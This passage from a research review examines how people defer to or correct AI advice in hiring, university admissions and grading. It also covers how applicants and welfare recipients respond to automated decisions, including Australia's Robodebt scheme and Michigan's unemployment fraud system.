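| Severely against White candidates | 9% (0%) | 14% (0%) |

Participants showed no significant racial preference by themselves, but they followed biased advice closely in both directions. The percentages make the effect on candidates look larger than it was, because even a participant who favoured White candidates still chose one of the others. If *P* is the share of decisions that favour White candidates, a qualified White candidate's chance of an interview is (1 + P) ÷ 2 and another qualified candidate's is (2 − P) ÷ 2. The disparity between them is

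G = P − 0.5

For well-paid jobs, White candidates got an interview 87.5% of the time under moderate bias in their favour, while other candidates got one 62.5% of the time, a gap of 25 percentage points. Severe bias produced a gap of about 40 points.

Taking the AI's suggestion was a reasonable way for these participants to break a tie, since the four candidates were equally good and they had about a minute for each. The discrimination is visible only across many decisions, and each participant saw severely biased advice just once.

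Wilson and colleagues also examined whether taking an implicit association test before the screening, rather than afterwards, weakened the effect. The test, which employers often use in training on unconscious bias, measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures that suggest high or low status. Participants who took it first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The change did not depend significantly on the AI's advice, so the test may have shifted people's preferences without making them more sceptical of the AI.

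Among participants who later said the advice had not been important to them, severely biased advice changed choices by only 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49% when it contradicted them. These participants may have resisted the advice only when they recognised a familiar prejudice. Experience of hiring made no detectable difference.

The participants had no stake in the result, and a real recruiter might have more time or be able to draw on an interview. Wilson and colleagues also discarded about a fifth of the decisions that passed the attention check, because an error had produced the wrong mix of neutral and moderate advice.

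### Managers who overrode a job test

Hiring managers sometimes reject advice that would have helped them. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015; final version published 2018) examined 15 firms that hired for similar low-skilled service jobs. The firms adopted an online test of technical skills, personality and reasoning. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red score, with green the best. Managers could see the scores but did not have to follow them.

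The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training, so turnover was expensive. After a workplace adopted the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer, which suggests that the scores were useful.

Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether managers improved on the scores by overriding them. They counted an "exception" each time a manager hired someone while passing over an applicant with a better colour, and divided the total by the largest number possible for that group of applicants:

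E = (yellow hired × green passed over + red hired × (green + yellow passed over)) ÷ maximum possible

Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The four greens passed over for the yellow count as four exceptions. Hiring both reds, the worst possible choice, would have made 16 exceptions, because each red would have been hired over eight greens and yellows. The exception rate is therefore 4/16, or 25%. The actual average rate was 22%.

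Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Stays were about 6% shorter for a one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's exception rate, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had mostly based their exceptions on good private information, more exceptions should have led to longer stays.

The data for this comparison do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than that applicant, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

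In the firms that recorded output per hour, which covered about a quarter of hires, managers who made more exceptions did not appear to hire more productive people. This suggests that they were not accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers.

The study is good evidence of algorithm aversion, or at least of poor overrides, in simple jobs where recruiters rarely work with the people they hire. It does not show that every manager should lose the power to override, since some may have had useful information. It also reports no results by race or sex. The closest evidence is David Autor and David Scarborough's 2008 study of a retail chain that adopted a job test. Minority applicants scored lower, but the test had no measurable effect on how many of them the stores hired, and both minority and other hires stayed longer than before.

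### How recruiters use language models

When a manager receives a coloured score for a job applicant, researchers can check whether the manager followed it. Language models now influence earlier stages of hiring, where there may be no record of managers overriding the AI's advice. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters about this influence between September and December 2025.

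The great majority of the recruiters felt in control. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" one said. Yet several used AI to write the job description, the interview questions and the scoring guide, and then to summarise the interviews for the hiring manager. One said that colleagues very rarely checked a summary against the transcript. Another used an AI agent to screen résumés and said she could "almost blindly" send the 15% it approved to an interview, but she still felt in control because she had given the agent its instructions.

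A hiring manager could have the power to reject any candidate and still depend on AI to define a good one. Similarly, in Anthropic's trial with data analysts, earlier choices shaped the final recommendation.

Some recruiters worked this way because management had told them to use more AI, and others because they feared falling behind colleagues or competitors. Recruiters also received large numbers of applications that they suspected candidates had written with AI. Some now treated a résumé that matched the job perfectly as a warning sign and relied more on "gut instinct" or their sense of who would fit the company's culture.

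Surati and colleagues argue that falling back on instinct in this way could increase bias. That is plausible, because a recruiter's own preferences can easily influence judgements of cultural fit. However, the interviews contain no data on who was hired. They also cannot show how common these habits are, because all the recruiters had used generative AI. One recruiter described a case in which AI helped an applicant. The recruiter had been reluctant to consider a woman whom a colleague already knew, but changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the woman, who also did well on the assessments.

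### Two admissions scores for one applicant

In the admissions experiment at a selective American university, a random choice between two models could determine whether an applicant's file showed a high or a low score. Lee and colleagues trained both models with the same method and the same kinds of information, but they used only the 2020–21 admissions cycle for one and added the previous year's data for the other.

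Equally accurate models can disagree because they make mistakes about different people. If two models each predict the right decision for 90 out of 100 applicants, but make their errors on different people, they disagree about 20 applicants. At the university, an applicant's two scores differed by about 15 percentile points on average, and the models disagreed most often about applicants in the middle of the ranking.

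A university that had stopped requiring standardised test scores wanted another way to direct its admissions officers' attention. The officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, with 10 for the applicants most likely to be admitted based on past decisions. They could read high-scoring files first or look again at one they might have overlooked, but the scores did not determine who was admitted. The officers did not know which model had produced each score.

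Lee and colleagues measured the effect on admission but did not report the ratings officers gave applicants. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and it did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened.

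This is strong evidence that officers did not simply follow the score, but it does not rule out a smaller influence. The margin of error allows an increase of up to about 1.1 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter from a base of 4.0%. Lee and colleagues also cannot tell whether officers gave the score little weight or took it seriously but ignored modest differences.

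The result means that officers mostly kept an arbitrary choice between two models from determining who was admitted. If the university had admitted people by score alone, changing the training data by one year could have changed who got in. The officers could also use essays, recommendation letters and their knowledge of the university's priorities. Reviewers with less information might not protect applicants as well.

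The experiment provides much less evidence about unfairness that both models share. Both were trained on the university's past decisions, so both could reproduce an old disadvantage that random assignment between them would not reveal. The second model scored underrepresented minority applicants and first-generation students about 0.05 higher than the first did. Showing reviewers the higher of the two scores raised minority applicants' admission rate by an estimated 1.6 percentage points, but with a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way.

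### The same wrong mark with two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with an incorrect suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A random half read that the mark came from a colleague, and the rest read that it came from an AI grader.

The exercise had five answers, and a checklist showed the teacher which were correct. Each teacher marked one of two versions. The "harsh" version had four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8, and the "lenient" version had only one, so the fair mark was 2.

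Goulas and colleagues call their outcome the "grading fairness gap":

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who raised the harsh 5 to a 7 would have a gap of 1. Despite its name, this measures accuracy and does not compare girls with boys or rich students with poor ones.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
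| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Every suggested mark was three points off. When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected slightly more than half of the error if they thought a colleague had made it, and slightly less than half if they thought an AI had. The raw difference is 0.2 points, or 14%. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subject and county, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%, which was statistically significant.

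The label made no significant difference when the mark was too generous, although the margin of error includes an effect of 0.3 points in either direction. Whatever the label, teachers corrected harsh marks more fully than generous ones, perhaps because they were reluctant to lower a student's mark.

The work and the suggestion were identical and the label was randomly assigned, so the label caused the difference in the harsh version. The experiment measures how much more people defer to AI than to a colleague. It does not measure total deference to either, because no group graded the work without a suggestion. It also does not test whether real AI graders are harsh, or whether their mistakes harm some students more than others.

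The explanation for the effect is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that a harsh AI was competent. But teachers answered the questions about competence after grading, so they may have been justifying a mark they had already given. They also rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because they had greater faith in its ability.

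The effect was significant among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, but not among the others. These differences are uncertain, though they give schools little reason to assume that teachers who are confident with technology will be the best at checking AI advice.

The task was also easier than normal grading, because the checklist nearly gave teachers the correct mark. It is worrying that so much of the error remained, but the grading didn't affect real students, and some teachers may not accept that the checklist determines a fair mark. Several commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or a student's family circumstances when they grade.

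### Deference, correction and who gained

Results differ across these settings partly because each study tests for a different mistake. Studies that use biased advice show whether reviewers accept too much advice, while those that use a useful job test also show whether reviewers reject too much.

| Setting | Deference | Correction | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screening (Wilson and colleagues) | High | Little correction of racial bias | Whichever racial group the advice favoured |
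| Job test (Hoffman and colleagues) | Partial | Overrides tended to produce shorter stays | Firms gained from the test; effects by race unknown |
| Admissions (Lee and colleagues) | None detected | No correct decision to compare with | No group detectably |
| Grading (Goulas and colleagues) | Greater for harsh marks with an AI label | About half of a harsh error | Students with generous marks kept some of the excess |

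Differences in the information reviewers had may explain much of the contrast between résumé screening and admissions. The people screening résumés were choosing among four nearly identical candidates, so the AI's recommendation was one of the few things that separated them. Admissions officers had each applicant's full file and a score that came without a recommendation. But no study varied these conditions within one workplace, and the officers' professional training could also explain some of the difference.

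People may also accept an AI's errors because correcting them takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the correct figure after rejecting a suggestion. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The effort of making corrections cannot explain the grading result, however, because teachers had to enter a mark whether or not they agreed with the suggestion.

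An employer could make corrections easier and still miss racial bias like that in the résumé experiment. Every shortlist there included a qualified candidate from each group, so a manager who checked the shortlists one at a time would have found nothing obviously wrong. To find the bias, the employer would have to compare recommendations and interview rates by race across many jobs.

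## How people respond to automated decisions about them

Some people abandon an application when they learn that software will judge them, and others may apply because of it. An employer that compares interview rates by race or sex will miss the people who never finished applying. After a decision, people can accept it, complain, pay or appeal. All of these responses can change the gap between groups, even if reviewers treat everyone as before.

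### Who applies when AI does the assessing

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web-developer job in the United States. They invited all 726 people who expressed interest, about three-quarters of them men, to answer five interview questions in writing. They told a random group that AI would evaluate their answers and the rest that a hiring team would, but the application was otherwise identical.

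| | Hiring team assesses | AI assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Women who completed the application | 52% | 69% |
| Men who completed the application | 60% | 48% |
| Women's share of completed applications | 22% | 29% |

The changes for women and for men were both statistically significant, but the rise in women's share of the pool was not (p = 0.11). The AI group included only about 55 women, by a rough calculation from the overall completion rates, so the estimate for women is imprecise.

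In a separate survey of 129 tech workers, women expected more bias from a human evaluator than from AI, while men expected about the same from both. This could explain why more women applied. Both groups also expected more competition when AI did the assessing, which might have discouraged some men from applying.

A change in who applies can alter inequality without any change in how reviewers behave. If *c* is the share of interested people in a group who complete the application, and *h* is the share of completed applications that lead to a job, an interested person's chance of getting the job is

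H = c × h

Suppose 200 women and 800 men are interested in a job, and reviewers hire one in ten applicants of each sex. If 50% of the women and 60% of the men complete the application, the employer hires 10 women and 48 men. If 70% of the women and 50% of the men complete it, the employer hires 14 women and 40 men. Women's share of the jobs rises from 17% to 26%, but an auditor who looked only at completed applications would find no disparity in hiring rates both times.

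In the experiment, tech employers scored women lower than men when they could see applicants' names, but this gap closed when they could also see the AI's scores. Together, the changes among applicants and employers more than doubled women's representation near the top of the ranking.

A larger experiment casts doubt on the idea that AI assessment attracts women. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomised 3,296 applicants for three kinds of tech job. Most had to record spoken answers on a website without an interviewer, and read that either AI or a hiring team would assess them. Completion was 3 percentage points lower among applicants told to expect AI assessment, a difference that was not statistically significant and was about the same for women and men. The results are consistent with a benefit to women, relative to men, of up to about 10 points, compared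 with 27 to 30 points in the first experiment. In that experiment, applicants typed their answers, and views of AI may have changed by 2024, but the larger study deserves more weight.

Whether applicants continued depended much more on having to record an interview than on who assessed it. In a control group that only had to click a link to remain under consideration, 85% did so. Of the 94 people invited to a live video interview, 68% took part, but only 40% of those asked to record one did. Many highly qualified applicants dropped out. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, although they were equally likely to click the link.

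Recorded interviews therefore increased the share of men in the pool. But the AI scored women higher than professional recruiters did for the same interviews, and the share of women on shortlists based on its scores was over 10 percentage points higher. An employer that adopted both tools could lose women at the interview stage but shortlist more of those who remained.

### Choosing a human or an AI interviewer

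Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and the AI agent told applicants so.

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI interviewer. Convenience probably explains part of this, because the AI could interview people straight away. The offer was also not quite neutral, since applicants who did not choose in time got a call from the AI agent, which explained how it worked and asked them to decide.

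Weaker candidates were more likely to choose the AI. Those who chose it averaged 3.14 on a six-level language test, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human, and did slightly worse on an analytical test. Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.7% received a job offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a human. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

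The effect on women is less clear. In a follow-up survey, 3.3% of applicants with an AI interviewer said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those with a human interviewer. But only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, and the 6.0% represents only about 20 people. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

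Letting applicants choose their interviewer could also leave weaker applicants worse off than random assignment would, if employers treat the choice as a clue to ability. This prediction comes from a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the experiment's data, described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*. The experiment did not include observations of employers using the choice this way.

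### What makes a decision seem fair

People judge a decision partly by whether they like the result. In a 2020 experiment, Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu told workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, that an algorithm decided who got a qualification that opens up better work. They varied whether the algorithm had approved or rejected the worker, and whether it made many more mistakes about some social groups than others. Workers rated the algorithm as fairer when it had approved them, and being approved affected their ratings more than learning that the algorithm was heavily biased did.

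Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, tested whether people see a decision differently when they think an AI made it. They used the same process to allocate university course topics to all 329 participants, but told some that a lecturer had decided and others that an AI had. Participants' views of the allocation depended on whether it was favourable, not on who they were told had made it.

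These results suggest that the people who benefit from a biased system are best placed to defend it. Someone it rejects may think it unfair but usually sees only their own result, and one result is not enough to show a pattern.

People's reactions also depend on the type of decision. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 172 studies that compared reactions to AI and to humans. On average, people favoured humans by 0.21 standard deviations (results file, *Descriptive Statistics*), which is a small effect. If you picked at random one person who had judged a human and one who had judged an AI, the first would have the more favourable view about 56% of the time. The preference for humans was stronger in legal and public-safety decisions (0.45) and in social welfare (0.40), and close to zero when the AI had little autonomy (0.05). Results varied widely around these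 averages, so a new study could easily find a preference for AI.

*Fair governance with humans and machines* compared four ways of making decisions about policing, school admissions and refugee placement, ranging from full human discretion to full automation. Participants rated fully automated decisions as the least fair and gave the highest ratings to decisions in which a person was heavily involved but used a machine's predictions. An agency can therefore gain public approval by adding a reviewer, even if the reviewer never corrects a mistake.

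Explaining an automated decision has inconsistent effects on how fair people think it is. In a 2019 laboratory study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Telling them what standard of fairness the algorithm followed did not make the division seem fairer, and explaining the results had mixed effects because some people then noticed that others had done better. Letting the group adjust the division did make it seem fairer. Only 13 of the 440 results in Zehnle and colleagues' data involved an AI that came with an explanation, too few to establish what effect explanations have.

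A chance to be heard by a person also seems to help after a rejection. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, Zhou and colleagues found in two studies that applicants rejected by an AI thought better of the organisation if a manager then reviewed the decision. This finding concerns applicants' opinion of the employer, not whether the manager changed the decision.

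### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

People are less angry about discrimination when an algorithm is responsible than when a person is. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues showed this in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, using eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. In the first study, 240 Americans read about either a human-resources specialist or an algorithm that rated résumés from one to five stars and discriminated against women. The scenario was based on an experimental tool that Amazon had scrapped.

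Across studies by Bigman and colleagues, participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The researchers attribute this to a belief that algorithms, unlike people, are not motivated by prejudice. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did.

If outrage leads people to complain or organise, an employer could face less pressure to fix a biased algorithm than to deal with a biased manager. But the participants were observers reading about a fictional case, not women who had lost a job.

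Algorithmic decisions can also make people intensely angry. In August 2020, after the government had cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic, a statistical model lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested in the streets, and the government dropped the model's grades within four days. The students all received their results on the same morning and could easily compare them, which rejected job applicants can seldom do.

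### Do stated views predict behaviour?

People's stated views predict the direction of their behaviour fairly well but its size poorly. In the Philippine experiment, 77% of survey respondents who expected AI to affect them positively at work chose the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to affect them negatively. About 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI.

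People may also choose an algorithm and then dislike its decisions. In *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*, Harris describes an experiment by Wolfgang Luhan and colleagues on dividing earnings between people. Most participants chose an algorithm over a human to make the decision, but they viewed the humans' decisions more favourably.

The study of recorded interviews allows a more direct comparison of survey answers with behavior. Avery and colleagues asked 606 people with suitable skills how likely they would be to complete an interview for the same jobs, on a scale from 0 to 10. The averages were 8.0 for a recorded interview and 8.8 for a live one, so the two looked almost equally acceptable. Real applicants completed them at rates of 40% and 68%. When the researchers counted only answers of 9 or 10 as a yes, the survey gave much closer figures of 47% and 69%. Respondents also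 thought recorded interviews were less fair and expected more competition, which may help explain why fewer applicants completed them.

Field evidence of this kind is rare. Only 21 of the 440 results in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis came from real-world settings. The preference for humans looked slightly weaker in studies that measured behaviour, but the difference could be due to chance.

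### Robodebt: when silence became a debt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, an automated decision stood unless the person disproved it. Centrelink, the government's welfare service, compared the income that people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. It had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, but under Robodebt it sent up to 20,000 letters a week.

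Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave only a total for the year. The system therefore divided the total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100:

benefit = 500 − 0.5 × (income − 100)

A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. She then has no work for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$500 in each. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, the benefit would have been only A$50. The system therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and issues a debt notice for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

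Averaging income gives the right figure for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. The false debts were issued to people with irregular work, such as casual staff and students, so the scheme was unequal before anybody responded to a letter.

Centrelink staff had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and could ask an employer for pay records. Robodebt passed this work to recipients, who had to explain the mismatch, often with payslips from several years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find the records, the system used the average. For a time, it could also add a 10% penalty. As in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, recipients had to prove they had done nothing wrong.

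When the Australian government unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people, 88% of them paid at least part of the money. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class-action settlement in 2021, found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people.

This does not mean that 88% believed the system or chose to comply. The government could deduct money from people's benefits or seize their tax refunds, and it used debt collectors. Deanna Amato first learned of her debt of more than A$2,700 when the government took her tax refund. Centrelink later checked her actual fortnightly income and found it had overpaid her by A$1.48.

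The number of people who contested a debt is less clear. Departmental figures show that the government reduced, waived or wrote off about one in six of the debts from the scheme's first two years. People who complained could therefore succeed, but their success did little for anyone else. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change the scheme. It kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019, shortly before it conceded Amato's case in the Federal Court.

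The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the scheme did especially serious harm to vulnerable people, including those with mental illness, unstable housing or little ability to use the online system. Centrelink relied on markers in people's files to identify those who needed extra help, but many vulnerable people had no marker. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt demands, and was confident that these were not the only such deaths.

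This evidence came largely from testimony and internal documents. It strongly supports the finding that vulnerable people suffered, but it does not measure how much more likely they were than others to pay a false debt.

### Who contests a decision elsewhere

Michigan's unemployment agency also treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. Between 2013 and 2015, it used software to accuse people of fraud and send them questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer checked. The system could automatically issue a fraud finding against anyone who did not reply in time. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these automated findings and reversed 93% of them.

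The Michigan figure is better evidence of error than the high success rates of American insurance appeals, because the state's review was not limited to cases people had chosen to appeal. It also shows that an appeals process can leave a very large number of wrong decisions in place. Neither source shows how people who appeal differ from those who do not in income, education, race or health. Such differences would matter because the group that contests decisions less often is left with more of the wrong ones, as with insurance denials.

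### Which responses researchers have measured

| Response | How it could change a gap between groups | Field evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completing an application | Narrows the gap if the disadvantaged group trusts AI more, and widens it if that group drops out more | Randomised; a large effect of AI assessment by gender in one experiment and none in a larger one; women slightly more likely to abandon recorded interviews |
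| Choosing an AI interviewer | Widens the gap if employers treat the choice as a sign of low ability | Choices measured; weaker applicants favour AI; the effect of employers' reactions only modelled |
| Feeling less outrage | Lets a gap persist if fewer people complain | Mostly hypothetical cases |
| Paying a false debt | Widens the gap if some people find it harder to produce records | Totals known for Robodebt; no reliable comparison of payment rates between groups |
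| Contesting a decision | Widens the gap if better-off people contest more often | Some overall rates known; little evidence on who contests |

The best evidence on how responses to automated decisions differ between groups concerns job applicants, who can apply elsewhere. People who depend on a benefit usually have no alternative, and much less is known about how their responses differ. An agency could study this fairly cheaply, because it already has records of who replied, paid and appealed. It could also contact a random sample of the people who never replied and check whether the decisions about them were right.
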